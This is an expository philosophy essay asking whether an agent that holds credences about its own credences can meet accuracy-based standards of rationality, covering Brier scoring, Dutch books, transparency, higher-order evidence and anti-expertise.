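# Can an agent that models its own credences be accuracy-rational?

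## What is an accurate credence, and what is a credence about oneself?

Formal epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies belief with mathematical tools, mainly probability theory. In its standard model, belief comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A forecaster who thinks rain is likely but not certain might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent's credences must obey the axioms of probability, a view called probabilism.

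There are two well-known ways to defend it. The older one, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, is that someone whose credences break the axioms will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The newer one is that credences that break the axioms are further from the truth than they need to be, however the facts turn out.

The accuracy-based defence of probabilism works well for beliefs about the weather, but it runs into difficulty when an agent's beliefs are about itself. People have opinions about how confident they are, how far to trust their own judgment and what they will do tomorrow, and holding some of these opinions affects whether they are true. A student who is sure of failing an exam may fail because of that belief. Can an agent with such beliefs still meet the standards of accuracy that the defence relies on?

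### Scoring a credence

Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. A logical truth gets credence 1, no proposition gets less than 0, and if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1, and that nobody should be more confident of a proposition than of something it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who violates this by being more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

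That person has plainly gone wrong, but it is harder to say what the mistake has to do with truth, because a credence of 0.7, unlike an outright belief, is neither true nor false. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) proposed treating a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. He borrowed a contrast between guessing and estimating from Richard Jeffrey. If a baseball player gets five hits, then two, three and nine are equally wrong as guesses, but three is a better estimate than two or nine because it is closer to five.

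The most common measure of closeness is the Brier penalty, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its truth value. A lower penalty means greater accuracy. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 in heavy rain and 0.9 in rain of some kind, and it drizzles. The first credence contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and the second contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a total penalty of 0.37.

Before the weather arrives, the forecaster can only work out an expected penalty, which is the average of the possible penalties weighted by her own credences. For heavy rain this comes to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Could she lower it by moving to 0.65? Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, do the sum, and the answer is no: the expected penalty rises to 0.2425. A little algebra shows why. If her credence is p and she considers switching to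 x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, so moving x away from p increases the expected inaccuracy by the square of the distance between them.

A penalty with this property is strictly proper, which means that an agent with coherent credences, calculating with those credences, always expects them to do better than any fixed alternative. Many natural-looking penalties are not strictly proper. If the forecaster's penalty were the unsquared distance from the truth, her expected penalty at 0.6 would be 0.48, and she could reduce it to 0.47 by shifting to 0.65. Joyce points out in *Accuracy and Coherence* that under this penalty, credence 1/6 in each face of a fair die gets a total of 5/3 whichever face comes up, while credence 0 in all six gets only 1. An agent could therefore guarantee itself a lower penalty by being certain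 that the die will land on no face.

Joyce defends strict propriety by arguing that, without it, some reasonable agents would have to regard their own credences as second best. He compares them to someone who says "it is raining, but I don't believe it". His argument assumes that any coherent credences could be the right ones to have in some situation, for instance when the agent knows the objective chances and nothing else relevant. That assumption seems modest for credences about dice and weather.

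### Why incoherent credences lose

Now take someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it stays dry, the same two squares come up in the other order, and the penalty is 0.52 again. Someone with 0.5 in each pays 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, rain or no rain. So the first person's credences are accuracy-dominated, meaning that some one alternative is more accurate in every possible world. (A possible world, here, is just a complete way for the facts in question to turn out.)

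Credences that sum to less than 1 are no better. In Joyce's example, credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation have an inaccuracy of 0.20 if the proposition is true and 1.00 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are more accurate in both cases, with inaccuracies of 0.18 and 0.98.

We can plot an agent's credence in rain on one axis and its credence in no rain on the other. The two possible worlds are then the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are exactly the points on the straight line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the actual world. If the agent's credences are off the line, moving to the nearest point on it brings them closer to both worlds. If they are already on the line, no move brings them closer to both, because moving along the line towards one world takes them further from the other, and moving off the line only adds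 distance.

Nothing here is special to two propositions or to the Brier penalty. Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences are always dominated by coherent ones, given six conditions on how to measure inaccuracy, and he later conceded that not all six were well justified and that they were stronger than he needed. The cleanest version comes from Predd and colleagues. Take any finite list of propositions and any penalty that adds up continuous, strictly proper scores for each. Then:

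- for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible world;
- for a coherent set of credences there is no alternative that does at least as well in every possible world.

Joyce proved a similar result in 2009 without assuming strict propriety, for lists of propositions exactly one of which is true. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) extends Predd and colleagues' result to strictly proper penalties that are not sums over propositions.

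The argument from the mathematics to probabilism needs one more premise, the decision-theoretic principle that it is irrational to choose an option when some alternative is better in every possible state and nothing dominates that alternative. This is about as weak as principles of rational choice get, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

The conclusion is also fairly weak. A person who is 0.99 confident of rain in the Sahara tomorrow and 0.01 confident of a dry day is coherent, and so is undominated. Philosophers who want a stronger standard usually require the best expected accuracy as well. An agent is accuracy-rational if it meets the standard under discussion, which may be either avoiding dominated credences or having the best expected accuracy. The difference hardly matters for the forecaster, since her coherent credences meet both standards, but it matters a good deal when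 an agent's credences are about itself.

### Beliefs about the believer

Some of an agent's beliefs about itself are about its current credences. An agent can be more or less confident that "My credence in rain is 0.7", as with any other proposition. Suppose a woman is 0.8 confident that her credence in rain is 0.7. If she is right, the inaccuracy of this second belief is 0.04. If her credence in rain is actually 0.65, the inaccuracy is 0.64. An agent is transparent if it is certain, and right, about what its current credences are. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires transparency.

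An agent can also doubt its credences even when it knows precisely what they are. It might, for example, doubt its calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the propositions she gives probability 0.7, about 70 percent are true, and likewise for other values. Calibration differs from accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from Joyce, two of four propositions are true. Someone with credence 1/2 in all four is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are true. A second person has credence 1 in both truths, and 0.1 and 0 in the two falsehoods. The 0.1 makes her calibration slightly off, but all her credences are closer to the truth, and her Brier penalty is 0.01, compared with 1.00 for the first person. The meteorologist A. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier penalty, averaged over propositions, splits exactly into two parts, one for miscalibration and one for failing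 to sort truths from falsehoods. An agent that doubts its accuracy may therefore doubt its calibration, its ability to sort truths from falsehoods, or both.

An agent can also have credences about its future credences and acts, such as whether it will be more confident tomorrow or go for a run. Bas van Fraassen proposed that today's credences should be a weighted average of the credences one might come to have. If tomorrow's news will leave a voter either 0.9 or 0.3 confident of a result, then a credence of 0.95 today is too high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew has an accuracy argument for this too. He argues that if today's credences are not such an average, then some other set of present and possible future credences has a lower combined penalty, whatever the facts and whichever future credences come about. Acts raise a further complication because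 people usually believe they will do what they intend to do, so a belief about one's own act is seldom independent of the act.

### The premise about possible worlds

The dominance theorem compares penalties world by world, and it treats the worlds, such as rain and no rain, as fixed whichever credences the agent has. This is harmless for credences about the weather. But if the woman with beliefs about her own credence in rain changes that credence from 0.7 to 0.65, "my credence in rain is 0.7" goes from true to false, and she is in a different world. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, observes that the usual definition of accuracy dominance counts the penalty of a set of credences even at worlds where the agent does not have those credences. Ordinary decision theory doesn't treat actions that way. It would be odd to judge carrying an umbrella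 by what happens in situations where one has left it at home.

So the argument for probabilism depends on the unstated premise that the same worlds are possible no matter which credences the agent holds. Decision theorists call the corresponding condition on choices "act-state independence".

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mind reader controls whether X is true. If the agent has credence 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation, the mind reader makes X true. If the agent has any other credences, the mind reader makes X false when the agent's credence in X is above 0.5, and true otherwise. The credences 0.8 and 0.1 are incoherent, and 0.85 and 0.15 dominate them, with a penalty of 0.045 rather than 0.05 if X is true and 1.445 rather than 1.45 if X is false. But if the agent switches for this reason, the mind reader makes X false, and the agent's penalty rises from 0.05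 to 1.445. The theorem is still correct because it compares the two sets of credences at a fixed world, and the agent can't make this switch without changing whether X is true.

Carr lists more familiar ways than mind reading for credences to affect what is true. Confidence can bring about success. A trendsetter who thinks that something is cool makes it cool. Some propositions refer to the believer's own attitude towards them, so their truth depends logically on that attitude.

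### The response function

We can describe most of these cases with a response function f, where f(x) is the chance that a given proposition is true if the agent holds credence x in it. A credence x is a fixed point if f(x) = x. An agent that notices its credence and works out the resulting chance has a reason to change that credence unless it is a fixed point.

For ordinary facts, f is constant. If the chance of rain is 0.7, it stays 0.7 whatever anyone thinks, so 0.7 is the only fixed point of f.

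In Carr's main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she will do it, so f(x) = x. The proposition that she will do the handstand is self-fulfilling, and every credence in it is a fixed point. If she is 0.2 confident, her chance is 0.2, and if she is certain, she will succeed.

Other propositions are self-refuting, meaning that believing them makes them less likely. Carr mentions a character in a television comedy, an actor auditioning for the part of a frightened prison inmate. If he expects to fail, he will look frightened and may well get the part. Suppose his chance of getting it is one minus his confidence that he will, so that f(x) = 1 − x. If he is 0.9 confident, his chance is only 0.1. His confidence equals his chance only when both are 1/2.

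In those three cases the graph of f has no breaks, and any such graph from x = 0 to x = 1 must meet the diagonal. A graph with a jump can miss it, as in a second yoga example, which Carr calls Frustrating Handstand. The student will succeed if her confidence is at most 1/2 and will fail if it is any higher, so f is 1 up to and including x = 1/2 and 0 above it, and it has no fixed point. If she notices that she is 0.5 confident, she can infer that she will succeed, but if she then becomes certain of success, she will fail.

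Having a fixed point and being accurate are different things. An agent that holds credence x in a proposition will incur, on average, a penalty of (x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)) for it, though philosophers dispute whether an average that counts the effects of holding the credence is the right one to judge it by. For the first handstand this comes to x(1 − x). All credences are fixed points, but 0 and 1 cost nothing while 1/2 costs 0.25. For the actor, the one fixed point is also the credence with the lowest average penalty, again 0.25. In Frustrating Handstand the lowest penalty is 0.25 as well, at a credence of exactly 1/2, and that is a credence the student can't keep once she notices that she has it. (Michael Caie has argued from cases of this kind that the most accurate credences can even be incoherent.)

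An agent that models its own credences raises two questions. Can it have consistent credences about itself, meaning credences it can know it has and still keep? And can those credences be as accurate as any it could have had?

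## Must a rational agent know its own credences?

In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush (2016) splits transparency into being certain about one's credences and being right about them, because an agent can meet one requirement without the other. Someone who is certain that her credence in rain is 0.7, when it is really 0.6, meets only the first.

Hardly anyone could meet the condition exactly. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, point out that nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of .523924357 and one of .523924358. People also make much larger mistakes about their credences. Roush follows Ramsey in taking a credence to be a disposition to act, so that being 0.7 confident of rain depends on how much one would stake on it, and people are often wrong about what they would do. She cites experiments in which people favoured some résumés over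 others that differed only in the racial associations of the applicant's name. Someone who does this may sincerely deny having a low opinion of the applicants she passed over, but on Ramsey's view she is wrong about her own credences.

An agent who doesn't know her own credences is missing a fact about herself. Is she also irrational, in the same way as someone who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain?

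### Where the knowledge would come from

Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, observes that outside a casino nobody can honestly give exact figures for their credences, though most people can tell that they are very confident of one thing and roughly fifty-fifty on another. The traditional account of how people know their credences, which he associates with David Lewis, is that they infer them from behaviour and circumstances, as they would a stranger's. But behaviour is weak evidence. Some theorems derive a single set of credences from a person's choices, but only by assuming that the credences obey the probability axioms, and critics see no reason to assume that of real people.

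The alternative is introspection. Ramsey rejected it because the strongest beliefs often come with practically no feeling, since nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. Dogramaci agrees about the feelings but doubts that introspection needs them. The brain may have a mechanism for detecting its own credences, or part of having a credence may be a disposition to recognise that one has it.

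Two other theories of introspection fit credences less easily, though he thinks both can be made to fit. One is Peter Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others. The other, called "transparency" in a different sense of the word, is the view that people learn what they think by attending to the world outside their minds (Blog of the APA, *Seeing Through Ourselves*, 2025).

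A detector can misfire and an interpretation can be wrong, so these theories make self-knowledge possible but not certain. Even an idealised reasoner may know its own credences only approximately. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a certain kind of computable reasoner becomes nearly certain of its own current probabilities, within margins that shrink over time. A requirement of full transparency would therefore make nearly everyone irrational, so it needs a strong argument.

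### The bet against Charlotte

The best-known argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together guarantee a loss. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Charlotte, who has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city but is only 0.8 confident that this is her credence.

A bookie now gives Charlotte 80p, and in return she promises to pay £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. This looks fair to her because she expects to pay out 0.8 × £1 = 80p. But her credence is 0.75, so she pays the £1 and loses 20p overall. The bookie needed to know only Charlotte's credences to predict that she would take the bet and lose. The same trick works on anyone who is less than certain of a truth about their own credences, and a similar one works on anyone who is certain of a falsehood about them.

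Mahtani finds the result hard to accept. A person can be coherent without knowing her blood group, and it is unclear why coherence should require her to know a particular fact about her credences.

Roush argues that Charlotte's loss shows ignorance rather than incoherence. Suppose a coin has landed heads under a cup. A bookie who has peeked can take money from someone who hasn't, but this only shows that she is ignorant. To show that she is incoherent, the bets would have to lose however the coin might have landed. Charlotte's bet likewise pays off in worlds where her credence about London is something other than 0.75, and it is a contingent fact that her credence is 0.75.

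The defender of the argument will reply that Charlotte's credences, unlike the coin, determine which bets she accepts, so we have to hold them fixed when we ask how her bets would turn out. Roush answers that we should hold fixed only the credence that determines this bet, the 0.8. Charlotte's 0.75 determines how she would bet on London, but in this bet it is what she is betting about. If we don't let it vary, we assume from the start that she should not be unsure of it. Roush's answer seems right, and it does not affect the Dutch book arguments for the ordinary probability axioms.

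Mahtani blocks the argument in another way. In logic, sentences are inconsistent if no reinterpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. She proposes, by analogy, that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money under every such reinterpretation. Her character Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He will pay £1.10 for two bets, exactly one of which returns £1, even if "whales" means fish and "mammals" means pencils. Charlotte's loss doesn't survive every reinterpretation. If "credence" means "half-credence", where a half-credence of 0.75 is a credence of 1.5, the sentence she bet against is false and she keeps the 80p.

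Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, objects that this account fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence, and that it doesn't defeat the argument for transparency either. For example, someone who is more confident that a ball is scarlet than that it is red has made a mistake, but if "scarlet" is allowed to mean "round", a bookie can't exploit the mistake under every interpretation. Mahtani's response to the argument for transparency depends on treating "credence" as a word whose meaning may vary, unlike "not" or "all". She concedes that the logical form of sentences about credences isn't obvious, and considerations about betting don't settle it. Roush's objection is safer because it doesn't depend on what that logical form is.

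### Supposing that one has a credence

A less direct argument for the same conclusion uses a principle called self-respect. An agent has self-respect if its credence in p, conditional on that credence being n, is n. If a coherent agent has self-respect and is certain that its credence in p is n, then its credence in p must be n. So if a Dutch book could establish self-respect, half of transparency would follow.

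Here is an example of such a Dutch book, with figures chosen to fit Roush's general argument. A woman is 0.5 confident that her credence in heads is 0.5, but on the supposition that it is, she has credence 0.7 in heads. A bookie sells her a £1 bet on heads for 70p, which is cancelled and refunded if her credence isn't 0.5. If it is 0.5, he also buys a £1 bet on heads from her for 50p. Finally, he sells her, for 5p, a side bet that pays 10p if her credence is 0.5. If her credence is 0.5, she loses 20p on the coin bets and wins 5p on the side bet, for a net loss of 15p. If it isn't, she loses the 5p she paid for the side bet.

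Roush replies that self-respect is not the only way to avoid a sure loss. An agent could instead treat the mere fact that it has a certain credence in heads as no evidence about the coin. Supposing that its credence in heads is 0.5 would then leave its actual credence in heads unchanged. She calls this rule No Gratuitous Interference, and restricts it to agents with no further opinions about how their credences relate to the truth. An agent that follows the rule never has two different prices for heads in the same world, so the bookie has no price difference to exploit. For agents who are right about their credences, the rule agrees with self-respect. Roush concludes that even gross ignorance of one's beliefs need not lead to a sure loss.

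Roush goes further and argues that uncertainty about one's credences can be an advantage. Suppose someone who is hiring may have a hidden bias against women. If she is certain that she is unbiased, she takes no precautions. If she has doubts, she takes the small trouble of removing names from the applications. In Roush's illustrative payoffs, the certain person gets 4 if she is unbiased and −3 if she is biased, while the doubtful person gets 1 or 3.

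Doubt is clearly better here than false certainty, but a transparent person would have neither, because she would know whether she was biased and therefore whether she needed to remove the names. Roush's case gives people who lack self-knowledge a good reason to admit it, but no reason to prefer lacking it.

### Does doubt wear a credence away?

Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, discusses a different argument, which goes back to David Hume. In it, someone has a credence of 0.95 in p and judges that she does, but she isn't certain of that judgment. According to the argument, a standard rule of conditional probability then requires her credence in p to fall below 0.95. Any doubt about her second-order credence would lower it further, and so on for higher orders. If this "erosion" were real, only agents that were certain of their own credences could keep their opinions.

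We can test this by writing out the sum. Suppose she is 0.8 confident that her credence in p is 0.95. The probability axioms then require

credence in p = 0.8 × (credence in p, supposing she has judged right) + 0.2 × (credence in p, supposing she has judged wrong).

If the first bracket is 0.95, the first term is 0.76. Her credence falls to 0.76 only if the second bracket is zero, which would mean she is certain that p is false given that she has misjudged her own mind. She has no obvious reason to think that. Under Roush's rule the second bracket is also 0.95, so the second term is 0.19 and her credence is 0.76 + 0.19 = 0.95. The same calculation works at every higher order.

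Self-respect allows doubt without erosion too, provided that the doubts balance. Her credence must then equal the average of the credences she thinks she might have. Let her be 0.8 confident that it is 0.95, and 0.1 confident of each of 0.91 and 0.99. The average is 0.95. (This takes at least three candidates. With only 0.95 and one other value, the average can't be 0.95 unless she is certain, so a two-value illustration in one of Roush's notes doesn't work, although her point that self-respect permits doubt survives.)

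Doubt about one's credences can't always lower them. If it did, it would lower the agent's credence of 0.05 in not-p along with her 0.95 in p, and the two would no longer add up to 1. For her credence in p to drop, she needs some reason to think her mistakes tend in one direction, for instance that she is usually overconfident. That is a doubt about her reliability, and it doesn't follow from uncertainty about what her credence is. Even repeated drops need not reduce her credence to zero. If the first were 0.01 and each later one half the size of the one before, her credence would approach 0.93.

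Parent's own answer is that certainty about one's credence is reasonable in some circumstances. He argues that if a person says "the probability of p is n" reflexively, it is a psychological law that she is expressing her own judgment. He then appeals to Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires credences to match what one takes the objective chances to be. If she is rational, her credence in p must be n, so hearing herself say it gives her a reason to be certain that it is. Parent presents this as a partial solution, and it covers only people who can be certain of both the psychological law and their own rationality. The person with the hidden bias might say "men and women are equally competent" without hesitation and still hire the men. The erosion argument fails even without Parent's solution, so it matters little whether the solution works.

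### Acting on credences one can't see

An agent that is unsure of its own credences still has to act. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the usual advice, to choose the option with the highest expected utility, goes wrong for such an agent. An option's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences.

They imagine Jane, whose credence in rain is 1/2 but who is only 1/2 confident that her credence is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and loses $1 if it is. Its expected value for her is 50 cents, so she takes it. She is bound to lose, because anyone in her exact state of mind has credence 1/2 in rain. She would not be bound to lose a bet on rain, because she could be in the same state of mind whether or not it rains.

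They propose weighing outcomes by the agent's credences conditional on its actual decision situation, which consists of its credences, desires and options, and they call this "self-confident" decision theory. Jane can conform to it without knowing what her credences are, as long as her acts depend on them in the right way. They compare her to a robot, Hal, whose builder can't make it certain of its own credences but can choose how its acts depend on them.

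In a second case, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50 percent sure of each. She also regards the weather as independent of which credence she has. She can buy either or both of two bets for 25 cents each:

- The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4.
- The second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6.

If her credence is in fact 0.6, she has credence 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 that the first bet will pay and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 that the second will, so she buys only the first. It can't pay, because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, the figures swap, and she buys only the second, which can't pay either. The self-confident Jane does the reverse. With credence 0.6, her conditional credences are 0 for the first bet and 0.4 for the second, so she buys the second.

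| Jane's credence and the weather | Maximising expected utility | Self-confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, rain | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| 0.6, dry | −25¢ | +75¢ |
| 0.4, rain | −25¢ | +75¢ |
| 0.4, dry | −25¢ | −25¢ |

The case is also a problem for Roush, because the ordinary Jane follows Roush's rule. If Jane's credence in rain is 0.6, it stays at 0.6 on the supposition that it is 0.4. Yet she loses 25 cents in every possible world. The rule does protect her against Roush's bookie, who trades at whatever price the agent's credences make fair in each world. But Isaacs and Levinstein's bookie names a fixed price that Jane can accept or refuse, and her credences lead her to take the wrong bet every time.

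This doesn't obviously make her incoherent. Whichever bet she buys could have paid off in some world she considers possible, and her loss is certain only because she would have bought a different bet in that world. But Roush's claim that her rule gives complete protection is too strong.

The obvious objection to self-confident decision theory is that nobody could use it as a guide. A self-confident agent would bet her life, for the chance of a nickel, that her credences are what they are, even while fully expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but answer that an agent unsure of her credences can't be guided by the ordinary theory either, since she doesn't know what it recommends. Their answer is fair up to a point, but an agent who is roughly right about her credences can usually follow the ordinary theory, and the nickel bet would terrify her. The objection is weaker for Hal,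 because its builder only cares how Hal's acts turn out. In either case, the self-confident agent gains by acting as a transparent agent would, so the theory assumes that self-knowledge is worth having.

### What accuracy requires

Charlotte's second-order credence of 0.8 incurs a Brier penalty of 0.04. The penalty would be zero if she were certain that her credence about London is 0.75 and left that credence unchanged. Are her credences therefore accuracy-dominated?

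Her credences are dominated if we count only the worlds in which her credence about London is 0.75, because in all of these a credence of 1 that it is 0.75 is more accurate than her 0.8. By that test, any agent that isn't transparent is dominated. But if we also count worlds in which she has some other credence about London, certainty doesn't dominate, because its inaccuracy there is 1, while that of 0.8 is only 0.64. This is another form of the dispute over the betting argument. As Carr noticed, the dominance theorem behind probabilism counts both kinds of world, so transparency doesn't follow from it as it stands.

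Expected accuracy doesn't require an agent to know its own credences either. The Brier penalty is strictly proper, so Charlotte expects a larger penalty if she talks herself into certainty than if she stays at 0.8. She does have a reason to find out what her credence is, since she expects a penalty of zero once she knows. In this respect her credences are like the weather or her blood group, because knowing them would make her more accurate, but she isn't irrational if she doesn't know them.

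Transparency matters more in the accuracy arguments about learning. Under the standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, an agent that gets some evidence adopts the credences it previously had on the supposition that the evidence is true. The accuracy argument for this rule is that an agent expects following it to leave its credences more accurate than any other policy would. The philosopher Nilanjan Das has argued that such arguments rely on the assumption that the agent has perfect introspective access to its evidence.

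A small example shows why they need to. A dial points to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a woman with poor eyesight can rule out only positions more than one step from the true one. She can rule out 3 if the pointer is at 1, 1 if it is at 3, and nothing if it is at 2. She starts with credence 1/3 that it is at 2. If she conditionalises, this rises to 1/2 when the pointer is at 1 or 3, and stays at 1/3 when it is at 2. Her average penalty for that proposition is then 0.31, compared with 0.22 if she had ignored the dial.

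Her evidence is never false, but she can't tell what it is. If she could, she would notice when it ruled nothing out and infer that the pointer was at 2. She also isn't transparent, because when the pointer is at 1, she can't rule out that it is at 2, where her credence would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, proves a result that explains what has gone wrong. Suppose an agent's initial credences equal the average of the credences it may come to have, and it knows its own credences and is certain of whatever it knows. Then, with probability 1, its possible bodies of evidence divide the possibilities into groups that don't overlap, and it forms its new credences by conditionalising on the group it is in. The woman at the dial breaks both conditions. Her possible bodies of evidence overlap, and her later credence that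 the pointer is at 2 averages 4/9, although she started at 1/3.

Accuracy thus gives her a reason to want better access to her own evidence and credences. But the argument that she should conditionalise because it will make her more accurate doesn't apply to her, since it presupposes the access she lacks.

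## Can a rational agent doubt that its credences are accurate?

An agent that knows exactly what its credences are may still wonder whether they are the right ones. It isn't puzzling to think that a friend is too confident of rain. But if a woman thinks that she herself is too confident, why doesn't she just become less confident? Two principles about credences make this question precise, and both seem to rule out her doubt.

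One of them is self-respect. Write c(p) for an agent's credence in p, and c(p | q) for its credence in p on the supposition that q is true. An agent has self-respect if

c(p | c(p) = n) = n.

Christensen (2007) shows in *Epistemic Self-Respect* that every coherent and transparent agent satisfies this formula. A transparent agent is either certain that its credence in p is n or certain that it isn't. If it is certain that it isn't, the conditional credence is undefined on the usual definition, so the agent can't violate the formula. If it is certain that its credence is n, supposing so changes nothing, and the conditional credence is c(p), which is n because transparent agents are right about their credences.

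The other principle is immodesty. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher David Lewis called a method of forming beliefs immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Coherent agents are immodest whenever the penalty is strictly proper, at least if the facts don't depend on what the agent believes. So a coherent agent can't expect any specific alternative credence to be more accurate than its own.

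Neither principle requires much self-confidence. Someone with credence 1/2 in each of a hundred propositions expects a total penalty of 25, and she can admit that she knows nothing about them. She can also expect a better-informed person to be more accurate than she is, provided she doesn't know what that person's credences are. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, points out that a coherent agent who is unsure of p would expect to gain from a policy of having credence 1 in p if p is true and 0 if it is false. But the agent can't follow that policy without knowing whether p is true.

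### Evidence about one's own thinking

Higher-order evidence is evidence about what one's evidence supports or how well one has reasoned from it. For example, if a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism and someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours, she learns that she may have reasoned badly. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this kind of news with ordinary evidence. A new weather forecast, for instance, may show that yesterday's credence in sun doesn't fit today's evidence without suggesting that anyone reasoned badly yesterday.

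Such evidence bears only on the conclusions of the person it is about. Roush (2017) observes in *Epistemic Self-Doubt* that a rested colleague who had reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no reason to give it up. By contrast, if someone thinks a cloth is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it, that evidence bears on the conclusions of everyone who relied on how the cloth looked.

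The doctor should presumably become less sure of the embolism. Suppose her credence in it is 0.95, and she accepts that exhausted doctors this confident are often wrong. Then her credence in an embolism, conditional on her credence being 0.95, seems to be lower than 0.95, which violates self-respect. A coherent and transparent doctor could not be in this state, but, as Roush argues, it would seem irrational for her not to be in it.

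Doubt is easier to accommodate when the agent has no reason to think its credences are too high rather than too low. Carr imagines Jane, whose credence in some hypothesis is 0.5. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence. The drug has no noticeable effects, and it doesn't stop her from knowing what her credences are. In fact there was no drug, and Jane is perfectly rational. Even so, she shouldn't be sure that her evidence supports a credence of 0.5. But she has no more reason to raise her credence than to lower it, so she can keep it at 0.5 without violating self-respect or immodesty.

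### Believing oneself to be an anti-expert

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that one is unreliable, meaning that one doesn't track the truth very well, from learning that one is anti-reliable, meaning that one tends to be wrong. They prove limits on how far a person can reasonably think herself mistaken. A simple version of such a limit follows from the probability axioms.

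Let A be the proposition "p is true if and only if my credence in p is below 1/2". An agent is an anti-expert about p if A is true of them. Suppose a coherent, transparent agent has credence x in p.

- If x is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is below 1/2. Given this, A is true exactly when p is true, so its credence in A is x, which is less than 1/2.
- If x is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain that its credence is not below 1/2. Given this, A is true exactly when p is false, so its credence in A is 1 − x, which is at most 1/2.

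An agent that is 0.8 confident of p can therefore be only 0.2 confident that it is an anti-expert about p, and one that is 0.3 confident of p can be only 0.3 confident that it is. The maximum is 1/2, which an agent can reach only if its credence in p is exactly 1/2. So no agent can be coherent, transparent and certain that it is an anti-expert about p all at once.

Slight uncertainty about its own credences raises the limit on an agent's credence in A only slightly. If the agent gives credence 0.05 to its credence in p being on the other side of 1/2 from where it really is, its credence in A can be at most 0.55. To be certain of A, a coherent agent would have to regard p and "my credence in p is below 1/2" as equivalent, and so be equally confident of both. If its credence in p were 0.7, it would be 0.7 confident of the falsehood that this credence was below 1/2. If its credence in p were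 0.3, it would be only 0.3 confident of the truth that this credence was below 1/2. Whatever its credence in p, it could never be more than half confident of the truth about which side of 1/2 that credence was on.

The same arithmetic applies to less extreme doubts. Roush considers someone whose credence in q is above 0.99, but who also has a credence above 0.05 that she is this confident of q and wrong. If she is transparent, her credence in not-q must then be above 0.05, so her credence in q is below 0.95, not above 0.99.

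This matters partly because someone can have good evidence for A. Suppose a neurologist has watched a machine work flawlessly on hundreds of people. The machine puts a person's brain into a certain state if and only if the person's credence that it is in that state is below 1/2. She then connects the machine to her own head. Her evidence for A is excellent, and the response function has no fixed point, since it is 1 for x below 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

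Egan and Elga hold that it is never rational to count oneself an anti-expert. They imagine a geology professor who learns from the record that Professor Z is usually wrong about geology, and then discovers that she is Professor Z. She should change her geological opinions, and then she will no longer be an anti-expert. This advice works for the professor because the geological facts don't depend on her opinions, but it doesn't help the neurologist, because the machine responds to whatever credence she switches to. To remain coherent and transparent, the neurologist can be at most 1/2 confident that the machine will work on her as it worked on everyone else.

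Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that real people can be more rational for believing they are anti-experts. The limit doesn't rule this out, since real people are neither perfectly coherent nor perfectly transparent. Some philosophers would give up coherence even for ideal agents.

### How much self-respect?

Christensen gives a counterexample to self-respect. Far more people believe that they are the Messiah than are the Messiah. Suppose some reputable psychologists tell him that most people from his culture, including those who sincerely deny it, have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. He should take seriously the possibility that he does too. But his credence that he is the Messiah, conditional on his having a credence of 0.0001 that he is, should surely be less than one in a million, while self-respect would require it to be 0.0001.

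The man in the Messiah case can distrust a particular credence only because he isn't certain what his credence is. Christensen argues that even an ideally rational agent should have some doubt about what its credences are, since it would have no grounds for being certain that it was ideal. The Messiah case needs very little doubt, because the man doesn't have the credence he distrusts and can give a low probability to having it.

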